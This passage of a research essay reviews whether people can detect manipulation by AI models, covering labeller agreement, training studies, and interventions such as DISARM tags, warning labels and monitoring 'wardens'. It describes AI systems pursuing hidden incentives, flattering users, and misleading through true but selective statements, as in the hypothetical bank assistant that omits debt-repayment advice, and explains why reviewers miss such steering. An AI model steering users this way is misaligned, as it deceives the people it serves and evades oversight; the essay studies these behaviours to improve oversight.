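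The transcripts contained some information about influence. When Shen and colleagues asked four AI models to read each conversation and predict the person's new rating, the predicted and actual changes correlated at about 0.4. But the models also saw the initial rating, which can help predict the change by itself, since someone who starts at 95 out of 100 cannot move much higher. The correlation may therefore come only partly from the text.

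A reviewer is still right to flag a failed appeal to fear. But if the visible attempts at manipulation are mostly not the ones that work, flagging them all will prevent little of the harm.

### How far people agree on what counts

Reviewers also need reliable labels to learn from, and people often disagree about which replies are manipulative. Researchers usually measure agreement between two labellers with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement they would reach by luck:

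κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each label 30 out of 100 replies as manipulative. If they chose the replies at random, we would expect them to agree on 58, including 9 that both call manipulative and 49 that neither does. If they actually agree on 76, kappa is (0.76 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.43, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

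Real labellers do about as well as this imaginary pair. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes work on an interface that warns users about a chatbot's tactics during a conversation. In a pilot, two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies and reached a kappa between 0.352 and 0.486. They had studied the subject closely, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain their disagreement. An AI classifier's agreement with them was barely above chance, with a kappa between 0.010 and 0.106.

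They dropped the classifier and used the manipulating model's plan instead. Before each reply, the model had to choose whether to use a tactic and which one, and the interface showed users its choice. Trainers could get labels the same way, without needing people to agree about the text. But some labels would then correspond to nothing a reader can see. This may be true of many DeepMind replies that served a hidden goal but contained none of the eight tactics.

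Agreement depends heavily on which replies people label. In the DeepMind study, the AI judge matched the experts' labels on 95% of clear examples. On a small set of difficult ones, the experts' agreement with the AI judge was only slightly above chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and their agreement with laypeople was slightly below it (−0.046). An earlier version of the judge had flagged every reply in the difficult set, so the set contained no obviously innocent ones, and leaving those out tends to lower such scores. Still, a reviewer who has mastered the clear examples may have learned little about the borderline ones.

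It also depends on the question. Shen and colleagues had two trained people rate some of their conversations:

| What they rated | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|
| Which tactic a single turn used | 0.47 |
| How manipulative the whole conversation was | 0.61 |
| How far the model pursued a hidden incentive | 0.80 |

Ratings of whole conversations, both for manipulation and for pursuit of the incentive, almost perfectly separated the versions with a hidden incentive from those without one. This is the most encouraging result for human review, but it rests on only 17 conversations. It suggests that people can more easily see where a conversation is heading than name the tactic in a particular sentence.

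### Persuasion by weight of facts

Manipulation may also be hard to see because the most effective method of persuasion, supplying facts and evidence, looks respectable. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 AI models try to persuade 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues. Of the strategies they gave the models, telling them to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two of the strategies taken from psychological research, appealing to the person's moral values and a technique called deep canvassing, did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

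Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the claims that a fact-checker could verify. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions tested, and 75% among models that had been through their developers' own training.

Rational persuasion consists of giving people relevant facts, so none of this has to be manipulation. But a model with a hidden goal can use the same method, and then its replies will contain none of the eight tactics. A large number of facts is not a warning sign in itself, because a thorough and honest answer also contains many.

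False claims would be a better sign. Overall, 81% of the claims were rated accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when its instructions stressed information, and 78% of the time otherwise. A reviewer who checks claims will therefore catch some of these conversations. However, the false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive, so a model could presumably avoid false claims and remain almost as persuasive. Checking is also a lot of work, since the unconstrained AI in a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), made about 37 checkable claims per conversation.

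### A reply in which every sentence is true

Text written to serve a hidden goal can contain few signs of it, as a hypothetical example shows. Ines has £6,000 in a savings account that pays 4% a year and owes £6,000 on a credit card that charges 24%, both with the same bank. She asks the bank's AI assistant what to do with her savings, and it replies: "Many advisers suggest keeping three to six months of expenses in savings. Your account pays 4%, and you can withdraw the money whenever you like. Setting up a direct debit for your card's minimum payment is an easy way to avoid late fees."

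Every sentence in the reply is true, and none uses fear, guilt, urgency or flattery. But the card costs Ines £1,440 a year in interest while her savings earn £240, so using the savings to clear the card would leave her £1,200 a year better off. The reply omits this, and its advice about minimum payments makes sense only if she keeps the debt.

A fact-checker would pass all three sentences. A reader who knows about personal finance would probably notice the gap, but by understanding interest rates rather than by recognizing manipulative language. Even that reader could not be sure the gap was a sign of manipulation, because Ines has a good reason to keep some money for emergencies, and a careless assistant with no hidden goal might have written the same thing.

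Ordinary assistants leave out important facts. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) describes a test of five models that remembered a user's preferences, such as a liking for short answers. These preferences led the models to drop facts that mattered to the user's decision, usually without telling the user. The rate ranged from 7% to 49% across models. Reviewers who treated every serious omission as manipulation would therefore raise many false alarms.

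People also find it hard to agree on which statements are true but misleading. When Jones and colleagues labelled their conversations for 14 features, human labellers agreed least on this one, with a kappa of 0.36. Only 1.4% of the 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements without false ones. That share may be higher in other settings, because the questions in this study had one correct answer, and it is hard to argue for a wrong answer without saying something false. The assistant advising Ines can mislead her without saying anything false.

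### What a reviewer would have to see

Whether the steering in Ines's case shows depends on what the reviewer can look at.

| What the reviewer has | Signs that may show | In Ines's case |
|---|---|---|
| The reply alone | Fear, guilt, flattery, false urgency, claims that a search can refute | None |
| The reply, her question and knowledge of the subject | A missing fact that would change the decision | No mention of the £1,200 a year |
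| Conversations with many customers | A fact missing for some customers but not for others | The assistant suggests clearing other banks' cards but not the bank's own |
| The assistant's instructions | Which omissions to look for | An instruction to keep customers borrowing |

AI reviewers can miss omissions for the same reason. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tested models on news previews (a headline and an image) that misled by leaving something out. The models often missed the problem because they didn't compare the preview with the full article. A human reviewer who sees only the assistant's reply has nothing to compare it with.

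Some steering is visible only across many conversations. When the chatbot in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues merely listed sponsored books first, only 38% of the books that suspicious participants named were sponsored. But anyone comparing the lists shown to a few hundred shoppers would have seen that the same books kept coming first.

Reading many conversations helps only if some of them show how the assistant behaves when it isn't steering the customer. A reviewer who read only conversations with customers who had the bank's own card would never see the assistant recommend clearing a debt. They might take the omission for its normal style, and long experience would then make the steering harder to notice.

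In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen points out that influence also depends on the user, the context and the length of the interaction, and can grow with repeated exposure. A reviewer who samples single replies from a month of conversations might find each one acceptable and miss where they were leading the user.

Knowing the goal makes the search much narrower. A reviewer who has read the instruction to keep customers borrowing will check whether advice about repayment is missing, and could spot the omission in Ines's conversation within seconds. This may partly explain why the two raters in Shen and colleagues' study agreed so well about the pursuit of hidden incentives, since they would have needed to know the incentive to rate it.

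The neonatal nurses could learn to recognise infection because the signs were present in the infant in front of them. A reviewer who reads one reply at a time can learn to recognise crude tactics in the same way, but practice on single replies will not teach her to see a pattern that appears only across conversations. Reading the system's instructions will not always help either, because if the system acquired its goal during training, there may be no instruction that states it. She would then have to infer the goal from what the system repeatedly leaves out.

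## Does training teach people to tell cases apart, or only to be suspicious?

Suppose a company sends a reviewer, Marta, on a course about AI manipulation. Before the course, she flags 47% of manipulative outputs and 39% of innocent ones, the same rates at which judges in Bond and DePaulo's review labelled lies and truths as lies. Afterwards she flags 60% and 52%. Both rates have risen by 13 percentage points, so the gap between them is still 8 points, and she is no better at telling manipulative outputs from innocent ones. A final test made up entirely of manipulative examples wouldn't show this. The course would look like a success because she now catches over a quarter more of them.

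| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 47% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 39% | 52% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Response bias (c) | +0.18 | −0.15 |
| Accuracy if half the outputs are manipulative | 54% | 54% |
| Accuracy if 5% of the outputs are manipulative | 60% | 49% |

Marta has lowered her threshold for flagging but is no better at telling manipulative outputs from innocent ones. If 5% of outputs are manipulative, she now makes six or seven more correct flags per thousand outputs and raises about 124 more false alarms. An organisation might accept that trade if a single miss would be disastrous, but it could have got the same result by asking Marta to flag more.

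Few studies have trained people to recognise manipulative AI outputs, but many have trained them to catch lies, false news, phishing and bad advice from AI. Many of these studies have Marta's problem, and some don't measure the false alarms that would reveal it.

### Lessons in catching liars

*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) pooled 30 experiments that compared trained people with an untrained control group. The trained people were more accurate by 0.33 standard deviations, or roughly four percentage points, enough to take someone from 54% to 58%. This conversion uses a standard deviation of about 11 points, which is how much scores vary by luck alone when each person judges about 20 statements, as in these experiments.

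Only 11 of the experiments reported results for lies and truths separately. In those, training improved the detection of lies by 0.42 standard deviations and the recognition of truths by 0.06, which could be chance. This is better than Marta did, since her gains in catching manipulation were matched by equal losses on the innocent outputs. On average, the trained judges caught more lies without doubting more truths, so they had probably learned to tell the two apart somewhat better. But the results for truths varied widely. Training made people significantly better at recognising truths in six of the 11 experiments and significantly worse in three.

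The results depended heavily on which cues people were taught. Courses on the signs of lying improved judgements of lies by 0.55 and barely changed judgements of truths (−0.05). Courses on the signs of truthfulness improved judgements of truths by 0.78 and judgements of lies by 0.25. Some of this improvement is bias. Hauch and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that deliberately taught useless cues. People taught supposed signs of lying called more statements lies, people taught supposed signs of honesty called more statements true, and untrained people did neither. A course with no valid content can therefore raise the hit rate for lies just by making people call more statements lies, and likewise for truths.

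The content of the training mattered too.

| What people learned from | Experiments | Gain in accuracy (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Cues in what the speaker says | 7 | 0.65 |
| A combination of methods | 9 | 0.34 |
| Cues in behaviour and voice | 10 | 0.28 |
| Feedback alone | 4 | 0.19 |

The cues in the first row include how much detail an account contains, whether the speaker corrects it spontaneously, and whether the speaker admits to forgetting things. They assume that a memory of a real event differs from an invention. An AI system recommending a contract isn't recalling an event, so reviewers can't use the list as it is. People do better when they attend to content instead of manner, and that general lesson might carry over.

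Companies sell courses in reading micro-expressions, which are very brief facial expressions that supposedly betray a hidden emotion. In *A Test of the Micro-Expressions Training Tool*, Jordan and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 90 people to such a course, a bogus course or no course, and had each of them judge five videos. Those who took the real course did no better than the others, and overall accuracy was slightly below chance.

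### Why feedback did so little

In lie detection, feedback produced the smallest gain of any training method, as the last row of the table shows. Without one unusually successful experiment, the gain falls to 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to train reviewers by practice. It also contrasts with Kahneman and Klein's account of expertise, in which people learn from prompt, unequivocal feedback, and with the results for Czech readers of AI text, who improved markedly after 17 corrected pairs.

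Hauch and colleagues suggest that feedback told people whether they were right but not which cues they should have used. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Czech readers weren't told which cues to use either. It also can't be that lies offer nothing to learn, since lessons about the content of statements did help.

A better explanation is that people saw too few examples for cues this faint. Imagine a trainee with a perfect memory who records one feature of every statement, learns afterwards which statements were lies, and compares the two averages. Suppose she wants the difference between them to be at least twice its standard error, a common rule of thumb for ruling out luck. If lies and truths differ on that feature by δ standard deviations, and half the statements are lies, she needs about

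N = 16 / δ²

statements. For the typical cue to lying, δ is about 0.1, so she would need 1,600. The amount of detail in an account is one of the better cues, with a δ of about 0.3, and would take about 180. A cue with a δ of 1 would take only 16. Real trainees don't keep perfect records and don't know in advance which feature to watch, so they would need more.

On this account, the Czech readers improved quickly because AI text differed from human text in large and frequent ways, while the judges of lies saw only a couple of dozen statements, too few to find the cues. It also explains why teaching the cues worked better. Researchers had already compared thousands of statements and could teach in a few minutes what a trainee would have needed weeks to discover.

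If this is right, reviewers could learn the blatant tactics from feedback alone in an afternoon. For faint signs, someone would first have to find them statistically in a large set of labelled outputs and then teach them. Feedback may still help once people know what to look for. In three of the lie detection experiments, trainees learned specific cues and also got feedback, and they gained 0.49, 0.54 and 1.50 standard deviations. Three experiments with such different results are weak evidence, but the best of the face-training studies used a similar method. Trainees were given six qualities to look for and worked out from labelled faces which answer each one suggested.

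Training sessions of 20 minutes or less had no effect, while longer ones produced gains of 0.4 to 0.5. Courses with practice examples did no better than those without (0.34 against 0.35), perhaps because a few examples add little when the cues are weak.

### Games that teach the tricks of misinformation

*Bad News*, a free browser game that more than a million people have played, is probably the closest existing thing to a course on manipulation tactics. The player plays someone who spreads misinformation and wins followers by using six techniques: impersonating people, playing on emotions, polarising groups, inventing conspiracies, discrediting opponents and trolling. The designers compare the game to a vaccine because a weakened dose of these techniques is supposed to protect players against real misinformation.

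In early evaluations, people rated the reliability of headlines before and after playing. Their ratings of false headlines fell, and the researchers took this as evidence that playing protected them. But the ratings would also fall if players had merely become more distrustful of everything, as Marta did.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, to separate the ability to tell headlines apart from general suspicion. Because people had rated the headlines on a scale, the reanalysis could test every possible threshold, counting only the highest rating as "true", then the top two ratings, and so on. Each threshold gives two rates, the share of true headlines that people accepted and the share of false headlines that they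 accepted. Plotting these rates against each other produces a curve. The further the curve bows away from the diagonal, the better people were at telling the headlines apart, wherever they set their own threshold.

When the true and false headlines were comparable, the curves hardly changed after the games. People had just become readier to call any headline false. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, list the results for individual experiments, including these four:

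| *Bad News* experiment | Participants | Change in telling true from false | Change in suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 198 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 2021, first experiment | 118 | 0.12 | 1.40 |
| 2021, second experiment | 110 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| 2022 | 1,216 | 0.02 | 0.37 |

(The changes are in standard deviations. All four increases in suspicion were statistically significant, and none of the changes in discrimination was.)

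Two other experiments showed better discrimination, but both had a flaw. In one, the researchers had written the false headlines, while the true ones had been widely reported. People therefore rated the true ones close to the maximum before playing and could hardly rate them higher afterwards. In the other, with 1,002 people in India, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may simply have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 150 Indian participants, swapped the sets for half of them, and found no significant change in discrimination or suspicion. Four other research teams repeated the 2020 experiment with more true tweets. In all four, the game reduced belief in true tweets as much, or almost as much, as belief in false ones.

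Supporters of the games have replied with a reanalysis of 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. In *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious in general. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls the standards of this work very high but points out that all the data came from the research group's own studies. If those studies shared a weakness, such as false headlines that were unrealistically easy to recognise, pooling them wouldn't remove it.

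The two sides may disagree less about discrimination than it seems. All four changes in the table are positive, if small, and single experiments could miss a small real benefit that is clear in a pool of 37,000 people. But the two sides can't both be right about suspicion, at least for *Bad News*. For a reviewer course, the independent teams' results probably deserve more weight, since the course would have to work for people who didn't design it.

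Adding feedback to the games seems to change what people learn. *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation* (Leder and colleagues, 2024) describes versions of *Bad News* and another game, *Harmony Square*, with added exercises that told players whether they had been right. In an experiment with 2,558 people, playing *Bad News* alone raised suspicion by 0.35 standard deviations and did not improve discrimination. With the exercises, suspicion rose by only 0.16 and discrimination improved by 0.06. In a later experiment, discrimination improved by 0.19 and suspicion fell slightly. These gains are small, but Leder and colleagues report that they came mainly from recognising real news more accurately, whereas Marta caught more manipulation only by wrongly flagging more innocent outputs.

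But practice with feedback doesn't always help. Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023), in *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment*, had some people practise on true and false headlines and learn the answers, with or without game elements. Others played *Bad News* or did nothing beforehand. Among the 282 American participants, the groups did not differ in how well they then told true headlines from false ones. This makes sense if the wording of a headline often gives no hint of whether it is true. Practice on headlines would then be like practice on the single reply to Ines, the bank customer with the card debt, where the words don't contain the answer either.

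### Phishing drills

Phishing is closer to manipulation than false news is, because the sender wants a particular person to do a particular thing. Employers have also trained far more people to resist phishing than anyone has trained to review AI. They usually send staff a fake phishing email and show a training page to anyone who clicks the link. The page appears within seconds of the mistake, which sounds like the rapid feedback that Kahneman and Klein ask for.

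Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested the method on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months of 2023. They used ten different emails and randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups for the whole period. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four groups, people who clicked saw either general advice or advice about the email they had just fallen for, as a page to read or a set of questions to answer.

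Trained employees clicked on 1.7 percentage points fewer of the emails than untrained employees did. The choice of email mattered far more, as a message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients and one about a change to the holiday policy fooled 30.8%. By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once. The organisation's compulsory annual security course made no visible difference, since people who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had taken it a year before.

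One reason is that people barely looked at the training. Employees completed only 24% of the sessions and left more than half within ten seconds. Those who had finished a question-and-answer session were 19% less likely to click later than those who had started one and given up. But each completed reading-only session was associated with an 18.5% higher chance of clicking. The training may not have caused either difference, because employees chose whether to finish, and only those who kept clicking could complete several sessions.

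Even the gain of 1.7 points may not reflect better judgement. The trial counted only clicks on fake phishing emails, not genuine emails that employees deleted or reported by mistake, so the trained groups may have become better at recognising phishing or just warier of links. In a different experiment that Ho and colleagues describe, people who got training did no better than people who got only an email warning them of consequences if they failed again. This points towards wariness, because such a warning doesn't teach people how to recognise phishing.

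The drills also correct only one kind of mistake. Employees find out at once if they click on a fake email, but get no feedback if they delete a real invoice. Anyone who adjusted their behaviour to this feedback would become more suspicious, whether or not they had learned to tell fake emails from real ones.

### Lessons about AI itself

Another approach is to explain how AI systems work and where they fail, in the hope that people will judge the output better. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tried this with 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. All read a short introduction to ChatGPT. About half also read about how it generates text, its limitations and how to use it wisely, which took a little over three minutes longer. All the pupils then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's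 answers, half of which were wrong, and decided each time whether to accept the answer or solve the puzzle themselves.

If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit and rejecting a correct one as a false alarm, the group averages give these results:

| | Introduction only | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong answers | 44% | 51% |
| Rejected correct answers | 19% | 37% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 0.73 | 0.37 |
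| Response bias (c) | +0.51 | +0.15 |

The small rise in the first row could easily be chance, but the much larger rise in the second row is harder to dismiss as chance. The sample is too small to establish that the lesson made pupils worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but nothing here suggests that it made them better. Even so, the pupils who took the lesson rated their new understanding of how ChatGPT works, and of how to use it wisely, higher than the other group did.

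Taking more time didn't clearly help either. Pupils who spent longer on the wrong answers accepted fewer of them, but pupils who spent longer on the correct answers also rejected more of them. Perhaps the pupils who hesitated already trusted ChatGPT less.

The lesson was very short, and ChatGPT's errors were not attempts to manipulate. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* also reports disappointing results from a simple warning. In its two experiments, people classified images with help from an AI adviser whose advice got worse as they went along. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to lower it. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Teaching students about AI improved how they regulated their use of a language model in a science task, though that is a different skill from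 telling the model's good answers from its bad ones.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested training against deliberate persuasion. In their tutorial, people spend about 15 minutes playing a language model that is being trained. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers, and choose between two responses to earn a reward. They also see examples of manipulation and write persuasive messages themselves. A control group watched a video about the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then talked with one of three AI agents. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children, the second tried to get money from people for no stated cause, and the third helped them choose a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "Featured". Participants knew that the money was not real.

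The tutorial cut the odds of being persuaded by an estimated 42%, though the true reduction could be close to zero. The reduction appeared with all three agents, including the one raising money for a real charity. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to make people more resistant to persuasion in general, whether it is manipulative or legitimate.

They also see some signs that the tutorial helped people tell the agents apart. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity than the control group did (an average of $72 against $63) and less to the agent with no cause ($43 against $61). These comparisons cover only the people each agent had persuaded, and the tutorial affected who those people were, so the tutorial may not have caused the differences.

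The other sign is that people who had done the tutorial rated the hotel agent as more truthful (6.17, against 5.31 in the control group). Fan and colleagues find this reassuring because they class the hotel agent as ethical. But the agent was steering people towards the featured hotels, and when ChatGPT-4o, the model behind it, labelled the agent's persuasion strategies, the most common were biased information and scarcity. It isn't clear that a reviewer who trusted that agent more after a course would have learned the right thing.

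Some lessons change the AI's answers more than the person's judgement. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) taught people about AI and how to write better prompts. Afterwards, the AI was less likely to repeat people's own wrong rankings back to them as advice. But mistakes people made earlier in a conversation still carried over into the AI's later answers, which made both the advice and people's final decisions worse.

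An AI that corrects people as they go may not train them either. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged news items before, during and after conversations with an AI that argued against false claims. They were much more accurate with its help, but over four weeks their accuracy without it declined. Supplying the right answers, as this AI did, differs from making people commit to an answer and then telling them whether it was right.

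### Correcting both kinds of mistake

The training that helped people tell cases apart mostly corrected them on good cases as well as bad ones. Every pair of Czech texts contained a human text and an AI text, so people could learn about both from each correction. The exercises added to *Bad News* mainly helped people judge real news. The game without those exercises, the text about ChatGPT and the phishing pages all focused on what can go wrong, and people who learned from them tended to become more suspicious, or at least showed no evidence of getting better at telling cases apart.

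The practice on headlines and the feedback on lies both show that correcting both kinds of mistake is not enough by itself. The material also has to contain signs strong enough that people can learn them from the number of examples they see, or someone has to find the signs first and point them out. Time matters too, mainly because people learn little from a page they close after ten seconds.

The lie detection research also suggests teaching reviewers the signs of honesty. A course could spend as much time on what a good answer contains as on manipulative tactics. A good answer to Ines's question about her savings would compare the interest on the card with the interest on the account. A reviewer who had learned to expect that comparison would notice when it was missing, and would have a reason to pass answers that included it. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI outputs. People trained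 on signs of truthfulness tend to become more trusting, so whoever runs the course would need to check for the opposite of Marta's problem.

Reviewers' ordinary work may create that opposite problem anyway. If colleagues investigate every output a reviewer flags, she will hear about her false alarms but rarely about the manipulative outputs she approved. She would be corrected only for trusting too little, the reverse of what happens in a phishing drill, and she could respond by flagging less and less without learning to tell manipulative outputs from honest ones.

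## Does noticing manipulation protect the person who notices it?

A reviewer who has learned to tell manipulative outputs from honest ones could still be swayed by manipulation she notices. This matters a great deal if she is a doctor or a loan officer who has to make a decision after reading the advice, and less if she only reads transcripts and reports the bad ones.

Noticing manipulation may not be enough to protect people from it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites five studies with 7,286 people in which lessons about emotional manipulation made people better at identifying it, but made them better at telling true from false only when combined with a reminder to think about accuracy. In another experiment it cites, people who recognized that an AI assistant was steering their consumer choices still often picked the promoted option.

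People who notice manipulation unprompted may differ in other ways from people who don't, so comparing the two groups doesn't show what effect noticing has. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random whom to tell about the manipulation. Two experiments from 2026 used this method, and their results were very different.

### A warning above the chat

In the warning-label experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that took their side. The chatbot was modelled on the flattering one in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. One group saw no label, while the others saw one above the chat for all eight turns. The mildest label said only that the chatbot was AI. A stronger one added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The strongest also warned that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

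The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The two stronger ones made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But people who saw the stronger banners were about as convinced that they had been in the right, and about as willing to apologise or make amends, as people who saw no banner.

The warnings may have slightly improved people's judgement of themselves, but a large benefit is unlikely. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that an improvement of less than 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter. The stronger banners reduced people's belief that they were right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, though the true reductions could be as large as 0.2. Every group talked with the flattering model, so it is also unclear how much influence the warnings could have removed.

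### A tag on each manipulative reply

DISARM, the interface that Smith and colleagues built to expose a chatbot's tactics, gives much more detailed warnings. They tested it on 488 people who asked an AI model for everyday advice, for instance about managing money. The model had a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging the person towards risky financial decisions. About half used an ordinary chat window, and the rest used DISARM.

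After the model's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply showed whether it used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. People who clicked on the reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it.

Participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation in which the model tried to raise that rating. The rating rose by an average of 15.3 points without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%.

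No real reviewer would have tags like these, because DISARM took them from the model's own plan for each reply. The experiment shows how much good information about manipulation can help someone, but not that anyone could get such information when a system's plans are hidden.

Even with the tags, people seldom confronted the model. Smith and colleagues classified the 1,927 messages that the DISARM group sent:

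| What the person did | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Carried on without resistance | 40.5% |
| Disputed what the model had said | 28.4% |
| Tried to change how it was responding, for example by asking for other options | 24.0% |
| Expressed disbelief, discomfort or anger | 7.0% |
| Challenged its motives | 4.6% |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some messages did more than one thing.)

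The count covers whole conversations, including the first few messages, which people sent before they saw the notice, so they may have resisted more often after seeing it than the count suggests. Nobody classified the other group's messages, so it isn't clear whether the tags led people to argue more. People who resisted more often tended to move less towards the model's aim, but those who challenged its motives more often did not reliably move less.

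The tags did not affect people's confidence in their final beliefs, which rose by about 11 points in both groups. If reviewers respond the same way, those who resist a manipulative conversation will feel as sure of themselves as those who give in to it.

### Why the results differ

| | Warning labels | DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI did | Told people that they had been in the right | Pushed people towards a belief that served a hidden aim |
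| What people learned | That the chatbot may flatter them | The tactic and the aim behind particular replies |
| When they learned it | From the start, in a fixed banner | From the third reply, as it happened |
| Largest change in opinion of the AI (standard deviations) | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Change in the belief the AI was promoting (standard deviations) | 0.09 at most, could be chance | 0.50 |

The simplest explanation is that DISARM was a stronger intervention than the labels, which had little effect on people's judgement of themselves or their opinion of the chatbot. In both experiments, people's opinion of the AI changed roughly twice as much as the belief it was promoting. This comparison is crude because the questions were different, but it suggests that the gap between noticing an AI's manipulation and resisting it may be smaller than it appeared in the label experiment.

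Even a general warning can help people resist AI persuasion. In two experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with an AI model that was trying to change their minds. Some participants first read a short general warning that AI models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present only one side of an issue. Overall, the warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48%.

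In the second experiment, some people also learned which way the model would argue. This had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning. Compared with the unwarned group, attitudes moved 3.5 points less among people who knew the direction and 3.2 points less among those who had only the general warning. The estimates are imprecise, so knowing the direction could still have a moderate benefit. It may add little in a political argument, where people can see which side the model is on. The DISARM model's aims were harder to guess, so naming them may have helped more.

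A better explanation may be the direction in which each AI pushed people. In the political experiments, the model argued against people's existing views unless these were near the middle. The DISARM model promoted statements that people had mostly doubted at the start. In both cases, suspicious people could resist by keeping their opinions. But the flattering model told people that they had been right all along. To resist it, they had to doubt themselves, and a warning about a chatbot gave them no particular reason to do that.

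This explanation is an inference, but it has some support. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study in which warnings failed to stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. Warnings worked in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, which were also about politics, so the subject is unlikely to explain the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood and validated, a feeling that none of their labels reduced. They also cite earlier research in which flattery still influenced people who recognised it as insincere.

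Timing might also matter. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot instructed to manipulate them in ten of its 28 replies. In one reply, it described a hotel warmly but gave a cheaper, better-rated one a single flat sentence. For some participants, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked whenever a second AI model flagged possible manipulation, and named the suspected kind.

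| Help that people received | How often they followed the manipulative recommendations |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| A briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60% |
| A briefing, plus writing an example of a manipulative message | 59% |
| Alerts during the chat, which people could dismiss | 54% |
| Alerts during the chat, which people had to answer in writing | 63% |

Only the alerts that people could dismiss made a statistically significant difference, but with 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show that they worked better than a briefing. Orchinik and Rand's warnings worked even though, like the briefing, they came before the conversation. Immediate alerts may help, but they don't seem to be necessary.

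Finally, people in the DISARM experiment had more influence to resist. Smith and colleagues chose the statements that people had changed their minds about most in an earlier study, and had people discuss topics they were unsure about. People's judgments of their own behaviour in a real quarrel are probably harder to change. The tags may also have affected the ratings themselves, since people who have just learned that a chatbot was pushing them towards a belief may keep their rating steady to avoid looking foolish.

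### Protection or general distrust

None of the participants in the DISARM or political experiments talked with an honest model, so someone who stopped believing anything a chatbot told her would have counted as well protected. Marta, the imaginary reviewer who flagged more of everything, would likewise have looked well trained to anyone who counted only hits. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, which is mildly reassuring, but measuring general trust is a poor substitute for testing how people respond to honest advice.

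*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) included that test. In the study, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI adviser, such as which of two candidates to hire or which fund to invest in. Two of each person's advisers were honest, and the other two secretly pushed for a poor choice. For some participants, another AI model, the "warden", read the conversation as it happened and privately advised them when it suspected manipulation.

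The dishonest advisers got their way 65% of the time without a warden and 30% of the time with one. The honest advisers' success at guiding people to the right decision fell by only 8.6 percentage points, so people with a warden had mostly become warier of the dishonest advisers.

Unlike DISARM, the warden could not see the adviser's private reasoning, and it was a weaker model than the adviser, so a real organisation could use one. But in the hiring task, it sometimes flagged an honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering, and its benefit in that task was small enough to be due to chance. The warden also suggested how to respond, so the improvement doesn't come purely from knowing about the manipulation.

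### Resisting without noticing

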